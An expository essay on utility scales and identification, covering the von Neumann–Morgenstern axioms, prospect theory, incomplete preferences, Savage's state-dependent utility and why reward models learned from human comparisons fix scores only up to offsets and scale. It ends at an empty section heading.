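# Learned utility functions: what data determine, what can be compared, and how to fix the scale for an AI's objective

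## What a utility scale is and why an AI's objective depends on it

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person likes better. Averages of these numbers, weighted by probability, also rank risky options as she ranks them. Decision theorists and economists devised utility functions to study rational choice. AI developers now estimate such a function from people's choices and then train a system to bring about the outcomes that score highest on it.

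A person's choices never completely determine the numbers that represent their utilities. Someone has to set the scale by picking which outcome counts as zero and how large one point is, as the makers of thermometers did. When one person faces one decision, the scale makes no difference, because every permissible set of numbers leads to the same choice. It can matter when a sum combines utilities from different sources, such as two people or one person in two different circumstances. An AI system that serves many people in many circumstances may well have an objective made of such sums, so the scale can change what the system does.

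### Preferences, gambles and expected utility

An outcome is a way things may turn out. A person prefers one option to another if she judges it more desirable, or more worth choosing, and is indifferent if she judges them equally so. *Decision Theory* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "preference" in this sense, for a judgment that explains choices. Many economists use it for the choices themselves, or for the disposition to make them. The difference matters when we infer wants from behaviour, because a hasty or mistaken choice is poorer evidence of what someone judges best than of what she does.

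Numbers can represent a person's ranking of a finite list of options if the ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Philosophers dispute both conditions. Probably not everyone can compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, for instance. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C would trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back, so she would end up with the same option and less money.

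A gamble, which decision theorists usually call a lottery, leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. To find its expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

EU(gamble) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

A utility function u for a person assigns a number to each outcome so that ranking her options, including gambles, by expected utility gives the same order as her own preferences.

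An observer can also use gambles to measure how far apart outcomes are in utility. *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, the observer offers her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two cities, and raises the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, this means u(Bangkok) = ¼·0 + ¾·1 = ¾. The method assumes that she ranks gambles by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences can be represented this way, and that those preferences determine everything about u except its zero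 and its unit.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated this for seven years and ended divided over what measurement means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed a more tractable question: in what ways can we change the numbers and still use them for the same purpose?

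An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. Averages of such numbers are unreliable, so a ranking of outcomes alone cannot guide choice under risk. Suppose one fifty-fifty gamble yields outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another yields outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If we renumber the best outcome from 5 to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5, which is higher than the first gamble's 3.

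On an interval scale, differences can be compared as well. Temperature is a familiar example, in which the zero point and the size of a degree are both conventions. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius correspond to 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and on both scales the rise from the first to the third is twice the rise from the first to the second. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit.

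Utilities measured by gambles behave in the same way. If we replace u with a·u + b, where a is greater than 0, the ranking of gambles stays the same. This replacement is called a positive affine transformation, and it changes only the unit and the zero. For example, setting a = 4 and b = 1 gives the traveller's Amsterdam the number 1, Cardiff 5 and Bangkok 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

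Lengths and weights are measured on a ratio scale, which has a natural zero and leaves only the unit to choose. The decision theory text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. The ratios between the traveller's utilities, however, depend on which set of numbers we use. Cardiff is worth five times as much as Amsterdam on the second set, but on the first the ratio is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

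People can easily claim a richer scale than they have. Narens (1981) observes that assuming a particular type of scale for a variable means making an empirical assumption about that variable. For example, someone who averages satisfaction scores out of ten assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, and may be wrong.

### What data can identify

More choices of the same kind would not reveal the traveller's "true" zero. In econometrics, a quantity is identified if, given a model, unlimited data of the type we have would uniquely determine it (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). Lewbel describes a case from 1915, when the economist Philip Wright noticed that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifting demand. A longer series of such prices and quantities would have made the supply curve more precise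 without revealing the demand curve.

Data that don't single out one utility function may still narrow the candidates to a family. A utility function is identified up to a set of transformations if the data fit exactly the functions that those transformations produce from a correct one. Choices between outcomes that are certain can identify a utility function at best up to order-preserving transformations, while choices between gambles can identify it up to positive affine transformations.

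Data can identify a feature of a function without identifying the whole function. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, call a feature identifiable if it is the same in every candidate function that would generate the same data. The traveller's utility for Bangkok is ¾ on one scale and 4 on another, so it is not identifiable, but Bangkok's position between the other cities is, since (¾ − 0)/(1 − 0) and (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) both equal ¾. The data therefore support a statement about a learned utility function only if the statement holds for every function the data allow. A statement that holds for only some of them depends on the choice of scale.

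### How utility functions enter AI

In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by trial and error with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The agent learns to maximise the expected sum of these numbers, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The discounted sum serves as the utility of the whole course of behaviour. In a board game, a designer can write the rewards by hand, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but nobody knows how to write a rule that scores the helpfulness of an answer to an arbitrary question.

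Developers of language models therefore often learn the scores from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, describes the standard procedure. Annotators, people whose judgments serve as training data, compare responses to the same prompt (the text given to the model) and mark the one they prefer. The developers then take a language model and replace its final output layer with a component that produces a single number. They adjust this network, called a reward model, until its numbers make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Finally, they train the assistant to produce responses that score highly, so the reward model's score serves as the objective in place of the annotators' judgments.

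In the usual statistical model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for them. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score by itself doesn't measure quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that users of a reward model either impose an extra constraint to fix the scores or read them only as comparisons.

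How much the same comparisons identify also depends on what the developers assume about the annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) contrasts two cases. If developers fix in advance how noisy the judgments are, comparisons identify the reward up to an added constant. If the noise can vary from response to response and developers must learn it too, comparisons alone cannot identify both a response's average reward and the spread around it.

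### Four comparisons

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on which comparisons the AI system has to make. The least demanding comparison is between outcomes for one person in one situation. A situation is the circumstances in which an outcome occurs, which means a state of the world in decision theory and a prompt in language-model training. The traveller makes this kind of comparison when choosing between Bangkok and a gamble on the other cities, as does an annotator choosing between two answers to one question. Neither comparison requires choosing a zero or a unit for the utility scale.

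A system may also have to compare outcomes across situations. A reward model might score two responses to a recipe request 1 and 2, and two responses to a question about drug doses 101 and 102. It would fit comparisons within each prompt equally well if the drug-dose responses also scored 1 and 2. A constant added to all utilities within one situation is called an offset, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding an offset for each prompt leaves the probabilities of the comparisons unchanged. Offsets don't affect an assistant that only picks the best response to each prompt. But a developer who keeps only responses that score above 50 would discard both recipes, however good they are.

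Gains can be as hard to compare across prompts as levels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a model that divides the reward differences at each prompt by that prompt's own scale. Multiplying both the scale and all the reward differences at one prompt by ten leaves the comparison scores unchanged. So without further information, such comparisons do not show whether a better answer to the dosage question is worth more than a better recipe.

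The same difficulty arises in the older problem of comparing utility between people. Suppose the traveller has a friend who ranks the three cities as she does and is also indifferent at a chance of ¾. *Decision Theory* says that their preferences do not entitle us to conclude that sending her to Cardiff and him to Bangkok would be as good as the reverse. One of them may love Cardiff while the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities, even though they make all the same choices. An interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's utility level or gain is larger or smaller than another's, therefore needs an assumption beyond their preferences.

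The last comparison arises even with a single user, when the system is unsure what she wants. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to the hypothesis that she wants a short answer and 20% to the hypothesis that she wants a thorough one. If the worse answer has utility 0 and the better one utility 1 under each hypothesis, the short answer has an expected utility of 0.8 and the thorough answer 0.2. If the utilities under the second hypothesis instead run from 0 to 100, the thorough answer's expected utility rises to 20, well above the short answer's 0.8. Each hypothesis still describes the same preferences as before, so evidence about which one is true would not tell the designer which range to use.

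Data that settle comparisons for one person in one situation can leave all other comparisons undetermined, because any positive affine transformation of her utilities in that situation leaves her choices there unchanged. One can therefore apply a different transformation to each situation, person or hypothesis, which changes the sums across them without contradicting any observed choice. Further choices sometimes settle these comparisons, for instance when one person chooses between gambles that span two situations. Otherwise, somebody has to add an assumption or adopt a rule.

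### Ana and Ben

Suppose an AI assistant acts for two people, Ana and Ben, and must bring about exactly one of three outcomes, A, B or C.

Ana prefers A to B and B to C. She is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with 60% probability and C otherwise. Ben ranks the three outcomes in the reverse order. He is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with 70% probability and A otherwise.

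Suppose Ana and Ben both rank gambles by expected utility and the assistant has made no mistake about either of them. It then knows each person's preferences over these outcomes completely: B lies six tenths of the way up from Ana's worst outcome to her best, and seven tenths of the way up from Ben's worst to his. A vote does not help, because Ana and Ben disagree about every pair of outcomes, so each pair ends in a tie. The assistant also cannot tell from their answers whether the step from C to A matters more to Ana than the step from A to C matters to Ben. Which outcome should it choose?

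## What choices between gambles determine

Ana's and Ben's utilities came from their answers about gambles, on the assumption that both rank gambles by expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences, called axioms, and proved that anyone who meets all four ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Their theory takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived both utilities and subjective probabilities from choices.

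### The four axioms

An outcome that is certain counts here as a gamble with only one possible result. The first two axioms extend completeness and transitivity from outcomes to gambles. Together they give Ana a single ranking of all gambles, but that ranking need not be based on expected utility. For example, someone who ranks gambles by their worst possible result satisfies both axioms.

Continuity requires that, for any gambles L, M and N, if Ana prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to her as M. This guarantees that an indifference point exists. Continuity excludes someone who looks only at worst results. To that person, any chance of C makes a gamble as bad as C, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People cross busy roads to buy something slightly cheaper, which counts against the common objection that no chance of death, however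 small, is worth taking for an extra euro.

Independence is the most important of the axioms. Suppose Ana gets N with some fixed probability whatever she does, and otherwise gets L or M, whichever she picked. Independence requires her to pick L here exactly when she prefers L to M outright. The reasoning is that her pick doesn't affect the chance of N, and makes no difference if N comes up. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's tastes satisfy the same condition for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. Coffee and milk end up in the same cup, whereas only one result of a gamble happens.

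### The standard gamble

One proof of the theorem constructs the utility function with the standard gamble, the method that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. If Ana's best outcome, A, has utility 1 and her worst, C, has utility 0, then her indifference between B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C gives u(B) = 0.6. An observer can then evaluate any other gamble by replacing B with this gamble between A and C.

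Suppose a gamble gives A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.3. Ana is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A with C otherwise, so by independence she is also indifferent to replacing B with that chance in the gamble. After the replacement, only A and C can happen, and the probability of A is 0.2 + 0.5·0.6 = 0.5. This equals her expected utility from the original gamble, 0.2·1 + 0.5·0.6 + 0.3·0.

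Every gamble reduces in this way to a chance of A, and independence also implies that she prefers a larger chance of A to a smaller one. Ranking gambles by expected utility therefore reproduces her ranking. For example, she would choose B, with a utility of 0.6, over the gamble above, with an expected utility of 0.5, although nobody asked her about that pair. With a hundred outcomes, the observer needs ninety-eight questions, one for each outcome between the best and the worst.

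Researchers still measure utilities this way. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) uses standard gambles over six states, the worst of which is death. The study reports its results with death at 0 and the best state at 1, but for the calculations it sets the second-worst state at 1 instead, which describes the same preferences. It does this because on the first scale the utilities of very cautious participants would be so close to 1 that rounding errors could make them look equal.

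### Which other numbers would do

Suppose v is any other function whose expected value ranks gambles as Ana does. She is indifferent between an outcome x and a gamble that gives A with probability u(x) and C otherwise, so v must give the two the same value:

v(x) = u(x)·v(A) + (1 − u(x))·v(C) = [v(A) − v(C)]·u(x) + v(C)

This has the form a·u(x) + b, with a = v(A) − v(C) and b = v(C). Ana prefers A to C, so a is greater than 0 and v is a positive affine transformation of u. Conversely, every positive affine transformation of u also represents Ana's preferences, because it changes the expected value of each gamble from EU to a·EU + b, which keeps the gambles in the same order.

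| Function | A | B | C | 60% chance of A, otherwise C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10u − 3 | 7 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| u² | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first two functions rank all gambles the same way. Squaring u keeps A above B and B above C, but it implies that Ana prefers the gamble to B, when she is indifferent between them.

On both of these scales, the step from B to A is two thirds as large as the step from C to B. This ratio means that when Ana has B, she will risk dropping to C for a chance of rising to A only if the odds of rising are better than 3 to 2.

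Utility levels have no such meaning. C has a utility of −3 on the second scale but 0 on the first, so the −3 does not show that C is bad for Ana. Moving the zero can also change how sums compare. On the first scale, B and C add up to 0.6, which is less than A's 1. If we add 1 to every utility, B and C add up to 2.6, which is more than A's 2.

### Choices without gambles

If Ana chose only between guaranteed outcomes, u² would fit her choices as well as u, and so would (100, 1, 0) or any other numbers in the same order. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that, roughly, a continuous utility function represents any preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous.

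Choices between certain outcomes can reveal more when each outcome has several parts. A holiday might consist of a hotel, a number of days and a standard of food. Suppose that the traveller's preferences over any selection of these parts do not depend on what the remaining parts happen to be, and that at least three parts matter to her. Under these conditions, and with continuity, Debreu showed in 1960 that a sum represents her preferences:

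V = v₁(hotel) + v₂(days) + v₃(food)

The separate functions are unique up to a shared unit and a separate constant for each. Differences in value can be compared through trade-offs that involve no risk. If a better hotel exactly makes up for cutting a traveller's holiday from ten days to seven, and the same improvement also makes up for cutting it from seven days to five, then the last three days are worth as much to her as the two before them.

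But V need not be her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Suppose V is never negative and she ranks gambles by the expected value of its square root. The square root gives the same order as V for holidays that involve no risk, so her trade-offs stay the same, but she is more cautious about gambles than someone who maximises the expected value of V.

### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Ana's answer of 0.6 could mean that B gives her six tenths of the improvement that A would. It could also mean that B gives her only half of that improvement, but she dislikes risk and wants a 60% chance before she will gamble. Her choices between gambles on A, B and C are the same in both cases.

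*Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) describes the older dispute from which this question arose. Early in the twentieth century, economists following Vilfredo Pareto stopped treating utility as a quantity of satisfaction and used it only to represent how a person's choices rank the options. In 1936 Franz Alt and others showed how to recover utility differences from judgments about strength of preference, such as preferring $10 to $0 more strongly than $110 to $100. Most economists dismissed these judgments as introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then derived utility differences from choices alone, which raised hopes that utility might again be treated as a quantity of satisfaction.

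Economists then agreed that the numbers were unique up to unit and zero, but denied that they measured how good an outcome is for the person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves remarked that they had more or less defined utility as whatever one may legitimately average. None of the four axioms refers to intensity, so it would be odd if the theorem yielded a measure of it. But intensity often explains caution about gambles. A person may refuse an even bet because the loss would hurt her more than the gain would please her. If this explains all her caution, the two readings of the numbers coincide.

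An assistant that chooses gambles for Ana can ignore the dispute, since it should act on 0.6 either way. The dispute matters when someone weighs Ana's gains against Ben's, as in the argument between John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen over whether such utilities can serve as a basis for utilitarianism. The dispute is also partly empirical, because people's caution may come from how they treat probabilities as well as from how they value outcomes.

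### Probability weighting

Many people prefer €3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of €4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of €4,000 to a 25% chance of €3,000. Each gamble in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so this pattern violates independence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory explains it by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p). The theory also includes loss aversion, a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains of the same size. People measure these gains and losses from a reference point, which is often what they think they already have.

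A common form of the weighting function, which Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, also use, is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the weights equal the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61, which overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones.

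Suppose someone gives the same answer as Ana, but weights probabilities with γ = 0.61 and sees A and B as gains over C. Her utility for B is then w(0.6), or about 0.47. Suppose we then ask her what chance of A she finds as good as a 50% chance of B, with C otherwise in both gambles. An observer who assumed expected utility would infer a utility of 0.6 for B from her first answer and expect her to say 30%. She will say about 11.5%, because w(0.115) and w(0.5)·0.47 are both about 0.20. From this second answer alone, the observer would put her utility for B at 0.115/0.5 = 0.23. Neither estimate matches her actual utility of about 0.47.

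Real distortions may be milder. Bleichrodt and colleagues had 65 economics students in Murcia value health states by five methods based on gambles. Prospect theory fitted the answers better than expected utility when one option was certain. When both options were gambles, the answers were consistent with both theories, perhaps because these students inflated small probabilities less than subjects in earlier studies had.

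A larger body of evidence comes from comparing two versions of the standard gamble. In the probability equivalence method, the observer fixes the certain outcome and varies the chance in the gamble, while in the certainty equivalence method, the observer fixes the gamble and varies the certain outcome. The two methods must agree for anyone who maximises expected utility, but *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) found serious inconsistencies between them in each of four experiments. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, reports that when the first method is used to convert a health state into a probability and the second to convert that probability back into a health state, the result is usually a better state than the original.

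Such differences can affect public spending. Health economists score a year of life from 0 (death) to 1 (full health) and use the scores to compare treatments. In *QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019), 97 students in Rotterdam imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. In the standard gamble, they weighed those years against a gamble between 20 healthy years and immediate death. In a time trade-off, which involves no risk, they said how many healthy years would be as good as the 20 years of illness. An answer of ten years, for instance, would give the illness a score of 0.5.

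| Health state | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Standard gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.492 |
| Middle | 0.706 | 0.605 | 0.456 | 0.442 |
| Worst | 0.518 | 0.390 | 0.319 | 0.279 |

Over 20 years, the uncorrected gap for the worst state amounts to about two and a half years of full health. After correcting for each student's own probability weighting, loss aversion and valuation of extra years, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant. Significant gaps remained when Lipman and colleagues instead assumed standard formulas for the weighting and the valuation of extra years. The corrections also assume that people take the years of illness as their reference point. Applying them moved the mildest state's score further from its official Dutch score of 0.876. The agreement between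 the corrected scores is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that either score is right.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker had earlier proposed this kind of correction in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). Their method is to estimate a person's utility function together with her probability weighting and loss aversion, then keep only the utility function. Sugden objects to calling the result her true preferences, because expected utility theory contains no such concept. The theory requires a rational person to act on some consistent ordering, but many orderings are consistent, and inconsistent answers do not show which one is hers. He thinks the method is defensible if public decision-makers present it as their own way of making people's preferences consistent for public use.

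### Measuring utility with unknown weights

The observer can sometimes avoid the problem by asking different questions. Wakker and Deneffe proposed the trade-off method in 1996. Suppose a person is indifferent between these two gambles:

- a 50% chance of €160, otherwise €10
- a 50% chance of €100, otherwise €50

Now replace the €100 with €160 and ask what amount must replace the original €160 to restore indifference. Suppose she says €230. If w is the weight that she gives to the better result, the first answer implies

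w·[u(160) − u(100)] = (1 − w)·[u(50) − u(10)]

The second answer implies the same equation with u(230) − u(160) in the first brackets. The right-hand side has not changed, so the steps from €100 to €160 and from €160 to €230 are equal in utility, whatever w is. *Experience and rationality under risk* repeats this procedure to obtain a series of amounts equally spaced in utility. The method requires a longer interview with more complicated gambles.

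To study what utilities measure, Abdellaoui and colleagues elicited the utility of money in four ways: by the trade-off method, by direct judgments of strength of preference without any risk, by certainty equivalents for gambles with a chance of one third, and by certainty equivalents for gambles with a chance of two thirds. People distort a chance of one third very little but distort a chance of two thirds a good deal. When the analysis assumed expected utility, the first three measurements agreed and the fourth did not. All four agreed once the analysis allowed for probability weighting.

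This supports the strength-of-preference reading, because much of the apparent gap between risky and riskless utility came from the treatment of probabilities. But the evidence covers only sums of money, and finding no significant differences does not prove that the measurements are identical. The utilities were also measured with prospect theory, so the 0.6 inferred by assuming expected utility may still mix a person's tastes with her distortions of probability.

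### Incomplete preferences

Someone who handles probabilities perfectly can still violate completeness. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who called it "very dubious" whether completeness is an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without the axiom, found it hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

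Suppose instead that Ana is less decided. She prefers B to the gamble when the chance of A is below 50%, prefers the gamble when it is above 70%, and has no view in between. Having no view differs from being indifferent. If she were indifferent at 60%, raising the chance of A to 61% would make her prefer the gamble, but here she still has no view at 61%.

A set of utility functions can represent such preferences. Ana likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. When she is undecided, the two functions (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.7, 0) are enough. If the gamble offers a 60% chance of A, the first function gives it a higher expected utility than B and the second gives it a lower one, so Ana does not rank the two options.

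McCarthy and colleagues prove that preferences with such a representation must satisfy independence and a form of continuity. The converse holds whenever there are finitely many outcomes, as in Ana's case. It can fail when the space of gambles has uncountably many dimensions.

The set leaves more undetermined than a single function does, because a designer can rescale each function in it separately, as with the two hypotheses about how long an answer a user wants. Averaging Ana's two functions would place B 0.6 of the way from C to A, but about 0.7 of the way if the designer first multiplied the second function by 100.

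Whether it makes sense to average the functions depends on what they represent. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions two interpretations. The functions may represent the complete preferences of several parties who must agree unanimously, or the possible future tastes of one person who is unsure what those tastes will be. In the second case it is natural to weight each function by its probability, but that requires a common scale, which Ana's preferences do not determine.

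### Values that resist a single ranking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the way AI developers represent human values, because people's preferences can be incomplete. A reward function gives every outcome a single number, so it ranks every pair. But someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, without thinking they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. They worry that an AI system with a complete ordering would steer people towards particular careers or social structures before those people had formed a preference between them.

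Some argue that rational people should close such gaps because a trader could exploit anyone who doesn't. Someone might trade option A for option B, which she cannot compare with A, and then trade B for a slightly worse version of A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can protect herself by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. They add that many decision theorists require only that it be possible to fill the gaps consistently.

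Another reply accepts that some preferences are missing and gives up only the requirement of a single utility function. The undecided Ana's two functions are equivalent to giving B a utility interval from 0.5 to 0.7, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend interval-valued utilities and rewards with several components. This answers the objection that numbers cannot express a missing preference. An assistant still needs a rule for what to do when a preference is missing, such as asking Ana or leaving things as they are.

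The reply doesn't work for someone who puts political freedom strictly first and uses comfort only to break ties. Her preferences violate continuity, so no set of utility functions represents them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences alone is a poor guide to choices they have not yet faced. But they accept that people are often willing to trade off their values within a single task, and that a utility function may then serve well enough. If Ana, who was undecided, came to prefer B at 60%, an observer could rule out the first of her two functions but would still not know what had changed her mind or how she would judge a fourth outcome.

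## When the worth of an outcome depends on the situation

The standard gamble states the probabilities, but someone deciding whether to buy insurance or have an operation has to judge them herself. An observer who wants to learn her utilities from that decision must therefore infer her probabilities from it too. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that, under certain axioms, a person's choices determine both, but the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. The choices he considers cannot test that assumption.

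### Savage, Anscombe and Aumann

In Savage's theory, a state is one way the world may be, and the person cannot influence which state is true. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, buying travel insurance leaves her slightly poorer if the trip goes well and compensates her if it doesn't. The data are her preferences between all possible acts, including many that nobody could offer her.

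Savage assumes that she ranks the acts completely and transitively. His sure-thing principle serves as the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are. Two more axioms concern state independence. One requires that if she prefers $100 to $50 outright, she also prefers $100 to $50 in any event that makes a difference to her choices. The other requires that she would rather bet on the same one of two events whatever the prize is. An observer can then say that she thinks rain more probable than a home victory if she would rather bet on rain. The remaining axioms exclude someone who is indifferent to everything, and require that events can be divided into ever smaller parts.

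If she satisfies the axioms, she ranks acts by the expected value of a utility function u, using her own probability p for each event. According to the theorem, p is unique and u is unique up to positive affine transformations.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler route in 1963. Their acts resemble bets on a horse race in which the prize is a spin of a roulette wheel. Only the wheel's probabilities are known. With such prizes, the theorem needs few axioms beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and a finite number of states is enough. Anscombe and Aumann add that if someone would prefer one act's prize to another's in every state, judging the prizes on their own, she prefers that act. This axiom builds in state independence, and they claim the same uniqueness for their theorem as Savage did for his.

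### Probability times scale

Suppose a patient's illness will either flare up next year or stay quiet. Her choices fit a probability of 0.5 for each state and the same utility function u in both. They fit equally well if the probabilities are 0.8 for a flare-up and 0.2 for a quiet year, provided that we multiply u by 0.625 in the first case and by 2.5 in the second. For an act that gives x in a flare-up and y in a quiet year,

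0.8·0.625·u(x) + 0.2·2.5·u(y) = 0.5·u(x) + 0.5·u(y)

Every act keeps its expected utility, so the two descriptions predict the same choices between acts. Tsakas (2023) gives the general rule in *Belief identification by proxy*. If q is any other set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance, replacing p with q and multiplying the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) leaves all choices unchanged.

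Savage's theorem gives the probabilities of 0.5 because only they allow the same utility function to be used in both states. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the theorem implicitly assumes that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state. The axioms guarantee that a description with a common utility function exists, but that description may not be the true one.

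Tsakas illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it would cost her $10,000 if he recovers and gain her $90,000 if he doesn't. Let p be her probability that he recovers, and suppose an extra dollar is always worth g to her if he recovers and h if he doesn't. Her indifference means that

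p·g·10,000 = (1 − p)·h·90,000

If g and h are equal, p is 0.9. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth six times as much to her in that case, the same answer implies that p is only 0.6.

This affects how economists explain insurance. *State-Dependent Utility and Insurance Purchase Decisions* notes that full insurance is the standard benchmark when preferences don't depend on the state, given some other simplifying conditions. *Long Term Care Insurance with State-Dependent Preferences* instead assumes that needing care reduces the value of extra daily spending. In that model, nobody wants full insurance, even at an actuarially fair price, and some people want none. An analyst who assumed state-independent utility might conclude that these people underestimate their risk of needing care.

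### Aumann's objection

Aumann put a similar case to Savage in a letter. A man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer tries to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four versions of this case. In all of them, x dollars are worth x to the husband if she lives, but the versions differ in what x dollars are worth to him if she dies.

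Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, and her death would make him more cautious, so that x dollars would then be worth only √x to him. Compare a bet on her death with a bet on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, since 0.1·100 = 10 and 0.5·√100 = 5. With a prize of $9, he prefers to bet on her death, since 0.1·9 = 0.9 and 0.5·√9 = 1.5. This reversal violates Savage's axiom about prizes, so the observer can at least see that something is wrong. The observer can also see this with a husband who would become an ascetic if she died and prefer less money to more. He violates the other state-independence axiom, and his bets suggest that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event.

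The other two husbands satisfy every axiom, and each thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving. One would be so devastated by her death that money would mean nothing to him. Since he doesn't care what he receives if she dies, Savage's method assigns her death a probability of zero. The other would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. For him, probability times scale is 0.5 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies, so the method gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Baccelli concludes that even when all the axioms hold, choices establish only that the events that make a difference to them have some positive probability.

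If $100 for a widower and $100 for a husband are treated as different outcomes, the theorem requires the man to rank impossible acts, such as one that makes him a widower with $100 if his wife survives. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives a milder example, in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Tsakas reports that Savage admitted to Aumann that "the problem is serious" but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

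This ambiguity matters little if the aim is to predict the person's choices between acts, because every description predicts the same choices. It matters more when someone wants to combine her utilities with better probabilities. Jacques Drèze, an economist who worked on this problem from the 1950s, mentions the common view that medical decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities.

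Suppose the patient's doctor puts the chance of a flare-up at 0.3. A treatment would raise u by 4 points in a flare-up and lower it by 1 point in a quiet year. If u has the same scale in both states, the expected gain is 0.3·4 − 0.7·1 = 0.5, and the doctor should treat her. If u is instead multiplied by 0.625 in a flare-up and by 2.5 in a quiet year, the expected gain is 0.3·0.625·4 − 0.7·2.5·1 = −1, and he shouldn't. An AI assistant that knows more than its user faces the same problem.

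### Separating beliefs from utilities

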